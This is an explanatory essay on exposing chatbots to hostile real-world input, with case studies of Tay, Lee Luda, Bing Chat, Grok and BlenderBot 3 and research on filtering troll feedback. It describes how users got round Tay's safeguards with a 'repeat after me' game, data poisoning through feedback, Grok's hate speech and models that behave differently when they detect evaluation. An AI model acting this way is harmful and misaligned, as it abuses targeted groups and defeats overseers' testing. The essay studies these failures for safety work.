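# Should AI systems be exposed to hostile and harmful real-world inputs during development?

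## What counts as exposure, and why do people disagree about it?

A chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, is a program that answers people in ordinary language. Chatbots learn from text that people wrote, and after release almost anyone can type almost anything into them. Some of what people type is abusive, some is false, and some comes from users who are in distress or trying to trick the program. Developers have to decide how much of this input to expose a system to during development, and how much after release. Some people think a system becomes dependable only through this exposure, while others think it damages the system and hurts people in the process.

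*Negative real-world input* means abusive, toxic, manipulative, false or distressed text or behaviour from actual people, rather than material written for a laboratory. *Exposure* means letting such input reach a system. This can happen at several points in a chatbot's development, with very different effects.

### How developers build a chatbot

A chatbot is built on a language model, a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In *pretraining*, the first and largest training stage, the developer runs a huge body of text through the model and adjusts the weights so that it predicts each next word better. The model gives every possible next word a probability p, and the penalty is −log p for the word that actually came next. If that word is a slur in a forum post and the model gave it a probability of 1 in 100, the penalty is about 4.6. If later adjustments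 raise the probability to one half, the penalty falls to about 0.7. The penalty is calculated the same way for a recipe and a threat, so it doesn't distinguish text the model should copy from text it should only know about.

After pretraining, a model tends to continue whatever text it receives in the same style. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant. Developers adjust its weights again using examples of good replies, judgments by people or other models about which of two replies is better, or rewards for solving tasks. They now also rely on this stage for much of the improvement in what models can do, as heise online reported in *AI Safety Report 2026*.

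Release comes next and usually happens in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* separates research, internal deployment (the company uses the model under close monitoring) and external deployment. Developers add safeguards at each stage, such as filters on inputs and outputs. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes this layering across training, deployment and later monitoring as a strategy developers are adopting to limit the damage when any one safeguard fails.

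### Four routes into a system

Take a single message in which someone insults women and demands that the chatbot agree.

The message may be on a web page that the developer collected for pretraining, or in a set of examples for post-training. Training on it changes the model's weights, and every copy of the model includes that change. Developers who want to prevent this use *data filtering*, which removes selected material before training.

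User feedback is a less direct route. Suppose the chatbot agrees with the insult and the user gives it a thumbs-up. If the developer trains on such ratings, the chatbot becomes a little more likely to agree in later conversations with other people. *Organic data* consists of conversations and ratings from people who use a system for their own purposes, rather than from paid annotators. Meta collected such data from the public with BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot it released in 2022. Organic data shows what people really ask for, but its contributors are self-selected, and a determined group can supply far more than its share.

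In live conversation, the message has a narrower effect. The model reads it along with the rest of the exchange, and it affects the reply. The weights of an ordinary release don't change, so the next user gets the same model. Products that save notes about a user between conversations can extend the effect to later conversations, but only for that user.

Finally, a tester can send the message, record and score the reply, and discard the conversation, all without changing the model's weights. Deliberately trying to make a system misbehave in order to find its faults is called *red teaming*. Testers often write their own attacks, and those count as laboratory material. A test is exposure in the sense used here when its inputs come from real users, for instance from old conversation logs.

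The routes overlap. A company may store live conversations and train on them a month later, and a failed test usually leads someone to write new training examples. For the model, it matters whether anyone adjusts its weights afterwards, and on what data. A company can also be strict on one route and open on another. OpenAI's *Safety at every step*, a short public summary, lists "filtering harmful content" under teaching the model and the use of real-world feedback under a later step called sharing.

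### What the developer wants from it

People who argue about exposure often have different purposes in mind. One purpose is to make the model able to *produce* hostile material. A novelist may need a convincing bully, and a team building an automatic detector of toxicity (rude, hateful or abusive language) may need thousands of examples, though few developers want a chatbot that insults its users. Another purpose is to make the model *recognise* hostile material and answer it well. Developers commonly compute the training penalty on the reply alone, so that the model learns to produce a good reply rather than the insult that prompted it. The third purpose is to *find out* how the system reacts, which means recording its responses without training it towards a target.

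The remark that "a model has to see toxic text" can express any of these, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. A red team that breaks a chatbot with manipulative messages has shown that the chatbot needs better defences, but not that the developer should add many such messages to the pretraining data. Likewise, if a model becomes ruder after pretraining on abusive forums, that is not a reason to avoid testing it on abuse. People would probably disagree much less if each side said which purpose it meant, but some disagreement would remain, because testing a system in public has drawbacks even when nobody trains on the results.

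### Why friendly testing misleads

The technical argument for exposure starts from *distribution shift*, a difference between the inputs a system received in training or testing and those it receives in use. A system's overall failure rate is the average of its failure rates on each kind of input, weighted by how common each kind is. Suppose a chatbot fails on 0.1 per cent of polite messages and 5 per cent of hostile ones. If 1 per cent of messages in testing are hostile, the developer measures a failure rate of about 0.15 per cent. If 20 per cent are hostile after launch, the same model fails on about 1.1 per cent of messages, about seven times the rate measured in testing.

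A developer could correct for that with better estimates of the traffic, but two other problems are harder to correct. Some kinds of message may never have come up in testing, so nobody knows how often the system fails on them. Hostile users also change the mix of messages, because they search for whatever makes the system fail, tell one another, and send more of it. Friendly testers don't do this, so a good score from them can make a developer too confident.

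The number of conversations also matters. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations has roughly a one in ten chance of appearing in a test of 10,000, but it would occur about a hundred times a day in a service that handles ten million conversations daily.

The best-known example in this argument is Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Microsoft withdrew it from Twitter in March 2016, within a day of launch, because users had got it to post racist and sexist messages. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised and took responsibility. He wrote that his team had stress-tested Tay, added many filters and run user studies with diverse groups, but had missed the particular attack that worked, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* (2016). In the same post, Lee defended public release as a method, writing that to do AI right, one has to "iterate with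 many people and often in public forums". The technology site Motherboard quoted that line with approval, but found it strange that Microsoft had no tools ready for abuse, especially on Twitter.

OpenAI has since made similar observations based on far more users. After two years of giving outsiders access to its models, starting in June 2020, it reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. It spent more than six months on safety work between training GPT-4 and releasing it, but still wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* that there is "a limit to what we can learn in a lab". Most recently, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI said that test conditions will never perfectly match actual use. It had given a long-running model to a limited group inside the company, and the model did things that the existing tests had not captured.

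That last case is good evidence for distribution shift but weak evidence for hostile exposure. The trouble came from the model's own persistence on difficult tasks, and OpenAI found it through monitoring, without any public release. A developer could accept OpenAI's whole account and conclude only that realistic internal trials are worthwhile. However, some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to the press release in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. A developer therefore has reason to want some evidence from outside the laboratory.

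### What exposure can do

Opponents' first concern is that models imitate their training data. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting abuse just as it does for predicting any other text, so a model trained on more abuse may become better at writing it, even if nobody intends that. Whether that ability shows up in ordinary replies is an empirical question, and the answer depends heavily on post-training.

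In *data poisoning*, someone deliberately plants material in training data or feedback to change what the model learns. An open feedback channel is an obvious place to do it, because it lets strangers judge which replies are good. Lee blamed Tay's failure on a coordinated attack by a subset of users, so a small group may be enough if other users aren't pushing the model in any consistent direction. The risk of poisoning is not an objection to tests that don't change the model's weights.

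When a chatbot posts in public, its abuse can also reach people who never chose to use it. Zoe Quinn, a game developer and internet activist, was a target of Tay's messages. Quinn wrote on 24 March 2016, the day before Lee's post, that designers who do not ask "how could this be used to hurt someone" during design have failed. An opinion piece in The Hill draws a contrast with drug trials, in which participants give informed consent and the drug goes on sale only after passing several phases. The comparison is fair on consent, but it is a weaker argument against real-world evidence as such, because the same piece notes that researchers keep studying a drug in larger populations after approval.

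Quinn and Lee can both be right, though people often set their remarks against each other, because they were talking about different things. Quinn's question was about the kind of harm, and it was easy to see in 2016 that people on Twitter would try to turn a chatbot on others. Lee was writing about the specific method, which his team says it did not foresee. A designer who knows the kind of harm can limit it without knowing the method, for example by having a person check posts before they appear, or by not letting the system learn from strangers in real time. Lee conceded part of this when he said that Tay would return only once Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent. Since designers should expect some attacks they can't foresee, being surprised by one doesn't excuse releasing a system with nothing in place to contain it.

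### Iterative deployment

The fullest modern statement of the case for exposure is OpenAI's principle of *iterative deployment*, under which a developer releases a system, learns from how people use and misuse it, improves the safeguards, and releases the next one. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* bases the principle on a view of how AI will progress. OpenAI used to expect a sudden jump from toy systems to world-changing ones, in which case experience with today's systems would teach little and developers could prepare only by being extremely cautious. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, each with lessons for the next. It argues that developers must test in the real world because theory alone cannot predict every failure, and that gradual release also gives society time to adapt. Where the risks become unacceptable, it may instead test in secure settings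 or restrict a system to trusted users.

The argument depends on each new system resembling the last, and Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative doubts that this will hold. He told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and small changes, but that some of OpenAI's systems may differ a good deal from earlier ones. This seems right, particularly for hostile input. Lessons from insults typed into a chat window may not help a developer much with a system that reads strangers' emails and acts on them.

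Others in the same article object to this approach. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, called it "reckless experimenting on the public" because harmful behaviour may reach people before anyone has dealt with it. The psychologist Gary Marcus wanted proper sandboxing (running a system in a sealed-off environment) before release. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, had earlier recommended that Microsoft and OpenAI be more cautious and test new products in the lab first. OpenAI does test before release, so the dispute is over how much testing is enough.

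Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, is harder for the company to dismiss as a critic because he accepts iterative deployment. In 2019 OpenAI initially withheld its GPT-2 model, then released it in stages. OpenAI now describes that caution as disproportionate to the model's power. Brundage, who took part in the discussions, says the release was already iterative deployment, with lessons shared at each step. He worries about the burden of proof, because he reads OpenAI's account as requiring overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before anyone may slow a release.

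In October 2026 David Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches, resigned and wrote in The Atlantic that "the time for trial and error is over," according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. According to a fuller account in the Israeli newspaper Globes, *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*, he argues that a company that repairs its safeguards after each failure more or less guarantees more failures. He says these become more serious as the systems grow more capable, and after a bad enough one there may be no second attempt. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

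Robinson is mainly concerned about an irreversible loss of control over advanced AI, so his argument is strongest where a single failure could be catastrophic. It is weaker where the likely failure is an offensive reply, because a developer can usually withdraw the system, repair it and try again. That leaves Quinn's objection that the person who received the abuse had no say in the experiment.

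## What happened when chatbots met hostile users in public?

People often cite Tay together with three later chatbots. Scatter Lab, a startup in Seoul, switched off its companion chatbot Lee Luda in January 2021. Microsoft's search chatbot, Bing Chat, gave some users replies the company had not intended in February 2023. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler on the social network X in July 2025. Users played a part in each failure, but the harmful text got into the systems by different routes, and each developer would have needed different precautions. The usual account, in which hostile users corrupted all four chatbots, leaves out these differences.

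### Tay, March 2016

The stress tests that Peter Lee described in his apology were meant to make talking to Tay a positive experience. A team with that aim will naturally check whether the chatbot is pleasant and replies quickly, but may spend less time on what happens when someone tries to embarrass its maker.

Accounts of Tay's filters differ. Fortune (2016) reported the day after the launch that Microsoft had apparently put no automated filters on specific terms. Microsoft employees told BuzzFeed News that Tay had some filters for vulgarity and the like (*How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*). Tay also gave safe, stock answers on certain topics, such as Eric Garner, whom New York police killed in 2014.

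One exchange in the BuzzFeed News article suggests how these accounts fit together. When a user tried to goad Tay into an antisemitic remark, it replied that it was not one to comment on such issues. The user then switched to a game in which Tay repeated whatever followed the words "repeat after me". Some safeguard seems to have covered the replies Tay composed but not the ones it copied. A tester who only asked Tay for its opinions would have seen it decline and might have concluded that it was ready for release.

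Users found a similar weakness in a picture game. Tay could circle a face in a photograph and post a message over it, and someone gave it a photograph of Hitler. As word spread, more people joined in, including groups from the anonymous message boards 4chan and 8chan.

Copying explains many of the worst tweets, but not all. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered "It was made up" and added a clapping emoji. That reply did not come from the repeating game. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* reports that Microsoft built Tay's grasp of language from anonymised public data and text by professional comedians, so the words may have come from there. "It was made up" is an ordinary answer to a question about whether something happened, and a program that matches answers to questions by their form could produce it without having any text about the Holocaust in its data.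 The machine-learning researcher Stephen Merity, who writes as Smerity, argues that Tay was toxic before launch and that many of its worst tweets came from its training data, not from anything it learned afterwards.

The popular account is that Tay learned its abuse from Twitter. Microsoft had encouraged people to think that Tay learned from its users. Before the release, one of its researchers, Kati London, told BuzzFeed News that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it. If Tay did learn in this sense, one user's abuse would have changed its replies to other users, which repeating a sentence on command doesn't do. To distinguish learning from repetition, an engineer could put the same innocent questions to a copy of Tay saved before the launch and to the version that Microsoft switched off, and compare the answers.

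Microsoft never published such a comparison. Peter Lee admitted a "critical oversight for this specific attack" but did not say what it was, as Vanian (2016) pointed out in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. It is not publicly known whether Microsoft built the repeating game on purpose or Tay picked it up from data. People who cite Tay as proof that exposure corrupts a system are therefore relying on something nobody outside Microsoft can check. The public evidence shows that strangers could make Tay post abuse, but not that the abuse had any lasting effect on the model.

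Tay was online for about 16 hours and posted more than 96,000 tweets. Some of the abuse targeted individuals such as Quinn, and much of the rest publicly insulted whole groups. On 30 March Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during a test. It tweeted about smoking drugs, then got stuck in a loop and posted the same line several times a second to the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. The damage to Microsoft was mainly reputational. The company never brought Tay back after that, although it released a successor, Zo, in December 2016.

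### Why success in China did not carry over

Microsoft had some reason for confidence, because it had run a similar public chatbot, XiaoIce, in China since 2014. By March 2016 XiaoIce had 40 million followers on the Chinese social network Weibo and was chatting with 15 million of them, according to Vanian. Microsoft had also released a bot in Japan, and BuzzFeed News noted that the company had seen nothing like the attack on Tay in either country. Peter Lee wrote that XiaoIce's success had made his team wonder whether a chatbot would be as captivating in a very different culture.

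Vanian attributes the contrast to censorship. XiaoIce learned language from a heavily policed internet, where the authorities would probably have stopped people who tried to provoke it, while Tay learned language from Twitter. This is plausible, but people also wanted different things from the two chatbots. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* cites earlier reporting that many young Chinese users turned to XiaoIce when they had a broken heart or had lost a job. Someone looking for comfort has little reason to attack the chatbot. Nobody tested the two chatbots on the same users, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from censorship and how much from the way people used them.

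XiaoIce ran into a different problem in 2017, when a Chinese platform took it offline, apparently over politically awkward replies. Afterwards it avoided answering questions that contained politically sensitive terms.

Developers can collect data from a very large number of real users and still miss the kind of input that matters. If almost nobody on Weibo attempts a coordinated attack, 15 million users reveal no more about such attacks than 15,000 would. Microsoft had plenty of organic data from XiaoIce, but that data did not represent the hostile users it would encounter on Twitter.

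### Lee Luda, December 2020 to January 2021

Scatter Lab released Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female student, on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020. The company's chief executive, Kim Jong-youn, told Chae (2021), in *Lee Lu-da 2.0*, that about 2,000 people had used Luda in a six-month pilot before the launch. The company picked out biased and violent words from those conversations and stopped Luda from using them. After the launch, 820,000 people talked to Luda, and the list of blocked words turned out to be far too short.

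The difference in scale accounts for part of this, since a trick that none of 2,000 people think of can still occur to dozens among 820,000. A longer list of blocked words would not have solved the problem. When users mentioned lesbians, Luda replied, "I really hate them, they look disgusting", according to The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot 'Luda' will socialize in time* (2021). The reply contains no slur, and every word in it would be acceptable in a conversation about something else.

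Microsoft had said the attack on Tay surprised it, but Scatter Lab's chief executive wrote that, from the company's experience with earlier services, it was obvious that people would abuse Luda. Within a week of the launch, someone on Arca.live, an online forum with mostly male users, posted about sexualising the chatbot. Guides to turning it into a "sex slave" followed, with screenshots as proof. Scatter Lab had considered how people might use Luda to cause hurt, the question in Quinn's criticism of Tay, but it relied on a word list that could not prevent such use.

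The hateful replies probably did not come from Luda's users. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* describes what the country's privacy regulator later found about how the system worked. Scatter Lab ran two other apps to which people submitted their private KakaoTalk conversations, in one case to find out whether a partner was in love with them. The company trained Luda's model on about 9.4 billion of these messages from 600,000 users. It also put 100 million messages from women in their twenties into a database from which Luda selected its replies, so users were usually reading a sentence that a real woman had written to somebody else.

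According to Oh's 2025 conference paper on the case, *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics*, Luda did not learn from its conversations after release. The chief executive had also said Luda would not immediately learn from what users told it. Headlines saying users had taught Luda hate speech were therefore misleading. Users could choose the topic and steer the conversation, but the hateful words were most likely already in the company's own data.

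Oh questions this explanation because it is hard to believe that couples fill their private messages with hatred of gay people, and nobody outside the company has been able to check. The size of the database may resolve this difficulty. Even if only one message in 100,000 expressed disgust at some group of people, the database would hold 1,000 such messages. A program that selects fitting replies would tend to find them whenever a user raised the subject. Some of the sentences may not have been about people. "They look disgusting" could have been a remark about food.

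Scatter Lab defended the chatbot publicly on 8 January and suspended it on 11 or 12 January, after about 20 days online. By then the company also faced a privacy problem. Kim (2021) reported in The Korea Times that Luda had given out the names, addresses and bank account numbers of people who had used the company's app. The chief executive disputed this, telling Chae that the company had removed all letters and numbers from the database and that 19 of about 20 controversial screenshots were manipulated or partly blurred. The company had earlier admitted that its filters had missed some real names, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases.

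Independently of any screenshots, the regulator found that Scatter Lab had made no effort to delete or encrypt names, phone numbers and addresses in the messages it used for training. The company had also posted its models on the code-sharing site GitHub with 1,431 messages attached, which revealed 22 first names and 34 locations. Oh was most troubled that only the person who uploaded a conversation could have agreed to its use, while the other participant had no way of knowing about it.

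Luda hurt at least two groups, the minorities it insulted and the people whose private messages it reused. Shutting it down also hurt some users. The chief executive told Chae that the company had received many letters, including one from a user whom Luda had wished a happy birthday when even the user's parents had not.

Scatter Lab faced more serious consequences than Microsoft had. In April 2021 the regulator fined it 103.3 million won, about $93,000, for eight violations of the privacy law. The regulator decided that a line about "new service development" in the apps' terms did not amount to consent. About 400 people had sued the company that January, according to The Korea Herald's *AI chatbot mired in legal dispute over data collection* (2021). In June 2025 a court in Seoul awarded damages of up to 400,000 won a person, roughly $290, and rejected the argument that the training counted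 as scientific research. The company has appealed, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*. The fine and the damages were for the use of people's data, not for what Luda told its users, although those replies did more than anything else to make the case famous.

Koo reported in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded* that Scatter Lab had decided to discard the database and the model. The company began building a replacement. The new Luda would compose its own sentences instead of reusing people's messages, and three reviewers would check whether each piece of training data was discriminatory. The company also planned to use the hostile attacks as training material and to run trials with ordinary people. It published an ethics checklist in August 2022 and released the new version later that year.

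Scatter Lab could have used this relaunch to test its new methods by replaying recorded real attacks against both versions and counting the failures. Oh studied the checklist and the original controversy but not the new chatbot, so the study doesn't show whether the better methods worked. Scatter Lab's later role-play service, Zeta, gives some reason for doubt. Asia Economy's *High User Immersion on Scatter Lab's AI Platform 'Zeta'* found profanity and vulgar language rampant on the service when it had more than 2 million users, most of them in their teens and twenties. Zeta is a different product, so this is weak evidence about the new Luda.

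### Bing Chat, February 2023

Microsoft treated a limited release of Bing Chat as part of its testing, opening the chatbot to selected people in more than 169 countries. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first seven days, reported mostly good results. Of the users who rated the chatbot's answers, 71 per cent had given a thumbs-up, although such a figure can hide a serious problem that arises only in a few unusual conversations.

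A few sessions with Bing lasted two hours, and people used the chatbot for "social entertainment", which Microsoft had not fully envisioned. In sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, and users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or not in the tone Microsoft had designed. The company gave no examples and did not say how many sessions had these problems.

It offered two explanations. A very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes reflected the tone of the person asking. Both fit the way language models work, since a model predicts a likely continuation of the whole conversation so far. At the start, the developer's instructions make up most of that text. After 15 exchanges, much of it comes from the user and the model's own earlier replies. If the user has been making accusations and the model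 has begun to answer defensively, an angry reply is more likely than it was at the start. Once the model has produced one angry reply, another becomes even more likely.

The model's weights had not changed, so a new session started without the accumulated argument, and Microsoft considered adding a tool to let users start afresh. About ten days after the launch, it limited conversations to five exchanges a session and 50 a day. The session limit was well below the 15 exchanges at which Microsoft had noticed the trouble, and the company later relaxed the limits. Bing Chat stayed online throughout. Its replies went mainly to the people who had prompted them, so bystanders such as Quinn were much less exposed than they had been with Tay, though a user could still find a hostile reply upsetting.

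Microsoft argued that it had to build such a product publicly, with its users, because "this can't be done solely in the lab". Its own findings only partly support this claim. A paid tester could have kept a 15-question conversation going for two hours while trying to provoke the model, and would probably have found the same fault. Lab testing was less likely to reveal that people would spend an evening talking to a search engine for company. A developer learns this from real users and can then write a test for it. The limited release was a reasonable way to find this out, but Microsoft could have started with short sessions and extended them as it learned.

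### Grok, July 2025

xAI's chatbot Grok answers people publicly on X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI changed the code that supplied Grok's instructions. The next day Grok began posting antisemitic replies and praising Hitler, and at one point it called itself "MechaHitler". xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), mentions experiments the company ran after the failure but no test of the change before it went live.

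Musk at first mainly blamed users, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and so was open to manipulation. Yet Grok produced some of the Nazi references without being asked. The fuller statement a few days later gave the cause as the update, which had brought back old instructions that xAI no longer meant to use.

xAI found the three harmful lines by ablation, removing parts of the system one at a time and checking whether the fault disappeared. They were instructions not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in the reply, and to answer like a human and keep the exchange engaging. xAI concluded that together these instructions led Grok to put fitting in with earlier posts above its other rules, and so to reinforce any hate speech already in a thread.

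Bing Chat had done something similar two years earlier, but its mirroring was unintended and appeared after long provocation. Grok had an explicit instruction to mirror, and one extremist thread could be enough to trigger it. The model behind Grok was far more capable than anything Microsoft had in 2016, but that did not help, because capable models are good at following instructions and matching the tone of a conversation.

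The old instructions were active for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. Anyone who opened the affected threads could see the posts, including the Jewish users of X whom many of the posts attacked. The company apologised, removed the old code and published Grok's new instructions on GitHub. Some users complained that the fix had spoiled the chatbot and called for MechaHitler's return.

xAI's ablations also show what a test might have caught. The company could have saved some real threads containing extremist posts, run Grok on them before and after each change, and compared the replies, all without posting anything. This would have exposed the system to real hostility without putting the result in front of the public. It would have worked only if the engineers tested exactly the version that went live, however. The harmful lines came in by mistake, so a careful test of the instructions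 that xAI meant to use would have missed them.

### Reading the cases as evidence

A single well-documented case can refute a claim that something cannot happen. After Tay, no developer could reasonably assume that a chatbot that behaves well with friendly testers will behave well on Twitter. Some cases also establish a cause, some much more firmly than others. xAI removed instructions and observed the result, which is experimental evidence, though outsiders have only the company's word for it. Officials investigated Luda's data but not its individual replies. Microsoft gave plausible reasons for Bing's behaviour and almost none for Tay's.

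The developers also had a stake in how people understood each failure. Peter Lee blamed a coordinated attack, Musk blamed compliance with users, and Luda's chief executive compared the chatbot to a person who needs time to socialise properly. Oh objects to this last kind of comparison because it presents a company's decisions about data and design as a stage of growing up. The objection is a good one, because Luda was not going to learn from the users it insulted, and the company had chosen the messages Luda sent.

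Case reports are much worse at showing how often a chatbot fails. Luda had held 80 million conversations within days of its release, while the controversy concerned about 20 screenshots, by the chief executive's count. Dividing screenshots by conversations would greatly understate the failure rate, since most people who receive an offensive reply don't publish it. Treating the screenshots as typical would greatly overstate it, because the published replies are the most striking ones and a screenshot may leave out many earlier attempts. *Evaluating How Users Game and Display Conversation with Human-Like Agents* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies how users experiment with chatbots to see what they can get out of them and then show off the results online.

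The same chatbot can also give quite different answers to the same question. BlenderBot 3, Meta's research chatbot, described Mark Zuckerberg as "a good businessman" to one person and as "too creepy and manipulative" to another (Meyer, 2022), so a critic and a defender could each have published a genuine screenshot.

News reports don't show how often hostile users make chatbots fail. Newspapers don't cover unsuccessful attacks, so if a hundred companies released chatbots and four failed badly, the public would hear only about those four. Many other failures go unreported because they happen in private conversations that nobody publishes.

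The cases also cannot show what would have happened if the developers had shielded their systems more, or exposed them to more hostility, before release. That would require comparing two versions of a chatbot that met the same users and differed only in their earlier exposure to hostility. XiaoIce and Tay differed in language, country and audience. The two versions of Luda differed in their data, safeguards and method of composing replies, so even a clear improvement would not show which change had caused it.

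The companies could answer some of these questions without another public failure, because they have the complete conversations and not just the screenshots that outsiders see. A developer could draw 10,000 conversations at random, have people read them, and report how many included an abusive user and in how many of those the chatbot became abusive too. If 500 included an abusive user and the chatbot joined in 10 times, its failure rate with abusive users would be about 2 per cent. Outsiders could not work out that rate from screenshots, however many they collected.

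## Can a system learn from the public when some of the public is hostile?

In August 2022, Meta put its research chatbot, BlenderBot 3, on a public website and kept the conversations that users agreed to share. It later paid people to rate about 13,000 of the messages, and trained a new version of the chatbot on the conversations. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes the results, which are some of the best public evidence on whether a model can learn from conversations with real users without also learning the abuse in them.

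### The BlenderBot 3 demo

The demo opened to adults in the United States on Friday 5 August. Over the weekend BlenderBot 3 repeated antisemitic tropes and denied that Donald Trump had lost the 2020 election. It also told people that it was a Christian and a plumber, according to Meyer.

Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, defended the chatbot's public demo in a note added to Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022). She called the offensive replies painful, but argued that researchers need public demos to make conversational AI robust enough for real products. Meta had already collected 70,000 conversations, and users had flagged 0.11 per cent of the chatbot's replies as inappropriate. Users had to accept that the chatbot might say untrue or offensive things, and promise not to provoke it on purpose.

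Meyer found Pineau's argument fair and remarked on how much attitudes had changed since Microsoft withdrew Tay. But he worried that a chatbot trained only on Americans might not suit other countries well.

The 0.11 per cent figure is too reassuring, because only a quarter of participants gave any feedback. Between August and November, users flagged about 0.1 per cent of replies as inappropriate, but people Meta paid to judge a sample from the same period put the share at 1.1 per cent. A developer who relied on users' complaints would have underestimated the problem about tenfold.

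Meta took precautions that limited what a hostile user could do. A safety classifier, which labels messages safe or unsafe, checked the user's and the chatbot's messages, and the chatbot changed the subject if either looked unsafe. According to *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022), Meta also retrained the model in large batches and did not update it during conversations. That gave Meta time to decide which messages to learn from.

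### Helpers and trolls

To make that decision, Meta needed a way to tell sincere users from people trying to mislead the model. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) calls these groups helpers and trolls. The researchers tested several filters on a simple task, in which they used labels supplied by users to train a classifier to recognise unsafe messages. Paid workers had written the messages for an earlier study, but the researchers invented the users and their dishonesty, so they knew which labels were false.

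Each imaginary user contributed about ten messages. Half the users were trolls, who gave the wrong label 80 per cent of the time, so about 40 per cent of all labels were wrong. The classifier misclassified 4 per cent of new messages when trained on data from helpers alone, and 31 per cent when the trolls' data was included without filtering.

One remedy is to filter individual messages. The researchers divided the data into parts, trained a model on all but one, and used it to label the part left out. They repeated this for every part and removed each message where the model's label differed from the user's. This reduced the error rate to 19 per cent.

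Filtering by user relies on trolls' tendency to give false labels repeatedly. Suppose the checking model is right 80 per cent of the time. It will disagree with a helper on about two of ten messages, and with a troll of this kind on about seven. Five or six disagreements with the same person are therefore fairly strong evidence of trolling, although a single one is weak evidence. Even so, removing all the messages of suspicious users left an error rate of 23 per cent, worse than filtering by message. Ju and colleagues attribute this to the filter also discarding the trolls' honest labels, which were about a fifth of those they supplied.

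The best method removed the worst users and then filtered everyone else's messages one by one. Its error rate was 12 per cent, against 8 per cent when the researchers used their knowledge of the false labels to remove exactly the right messages. When there were no trolls, the filter raised the error rate only from 4 to 5 per cent.

No filtering method improved on unfiltered training against what the researchers call gaslight trolls, who submit only subtly abusive messages and always label them safe. The error rate was 21 per cent without filtering, 31 per cent when filtering by message, 38 per cent when filtering by user, and 28 per cent when doing both. The message filter found only 12 per cent of the false labels, and most of the labels it removed were honest.

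A likely reason is that the checking model learned from the same data it was supposed to check. If every subtle insult in the data is labeled "safe", the model has no examples to teach it otherwise. A developer can avoid this problem by checking users against labels from people it trusts.

Ju and colleagues did something like this in a small trial on real BlenderBot 3 conversations, using a classifier that other researchers had already trained. Paid workers labeled 527 messages from 81 conversations. Scoring each message together with the user's other messages identified the bad ones more accurately than scoring it alone. They tested only whether the method could find bad messages, and did not train a chatbot on the rest.

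### What it costs to drop hostile conversations

A cruder approach is to throw out every conversation in which the user seems hostile. Meta's data can be used to estimate what would be lost.

Xu and colleagues counted a conversation as adversarial if the safety classifier flagged more than 5 per cent of its messages, a cut-off they call "relatively arbitrary". By this measure, they describe about 30 per cent of conversations as adversarial. In the part of the data they analysed most closely, the share was 26 per cent (60,128 of 227,637).

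The adversarial conversations contained 713,184 user messages. Paid raters judged 54.5 per cent of a sample to be bad, which implies about 389,000 bad messages. The other conversations, which Xu and colleagues call standard, contained 1,745,415 user messages. Only 24.6 per cent of these were bad, but that still comes to about 429,000. Dropping every adversarial conversation would therefore remove just under half of the bad messages. It would also remove about 324,000 good ones, and a quarter of the remaining messages would still be bad.

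Raters judged 23 per cent of user messages in adversarial conversations to be inappropriate, compared with 4.8 per cent in standard ones. Many of these messages were not hostile, because raters also marked a message as inappropriate if it made no sense or ignored what the chatbot had just said. Dropping the adversarial conversations would remove about two-thirds of the inappropriate messages. The rest, about 84,000, came from people whose conversations mostly looked normal.

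A stricter cut-off catches more bad messages but also rejects far more good ones. Xu and colleagues also give figures for cut-offs of 2 and 1 per cent, which can be used to make the same estimates.

| A conversation is adversarial if the classifier flags | Conversations dropped | Bad user messages removed | Good user messages lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| more than 5% of messages | 26% | 48% | 20% |
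| more than 2% of messages | 42% | 73% | 43% |
| more than 1% of messages | 47% | 81% | 56% |

Between about a quarter and nearly a half of the same conversations count as "adversarial", depending on the cut-off. The 30 per cent figure that some people quote as the share of hostile users reflects one choice of cut-off.

The amount of hostility also depends on how people come to the chatbot. Meta had run a small advertising campaign before the launch, and the users it attracted were much less adversarial. After the press coverage, many people wanted to talk about divisive politics, or about Meta and its chief executive. In an earlier Meta project, a role-playing game that awarded points for staying in character, most players behaved well. A developer can therefore reduce hostility somewhat through product design.

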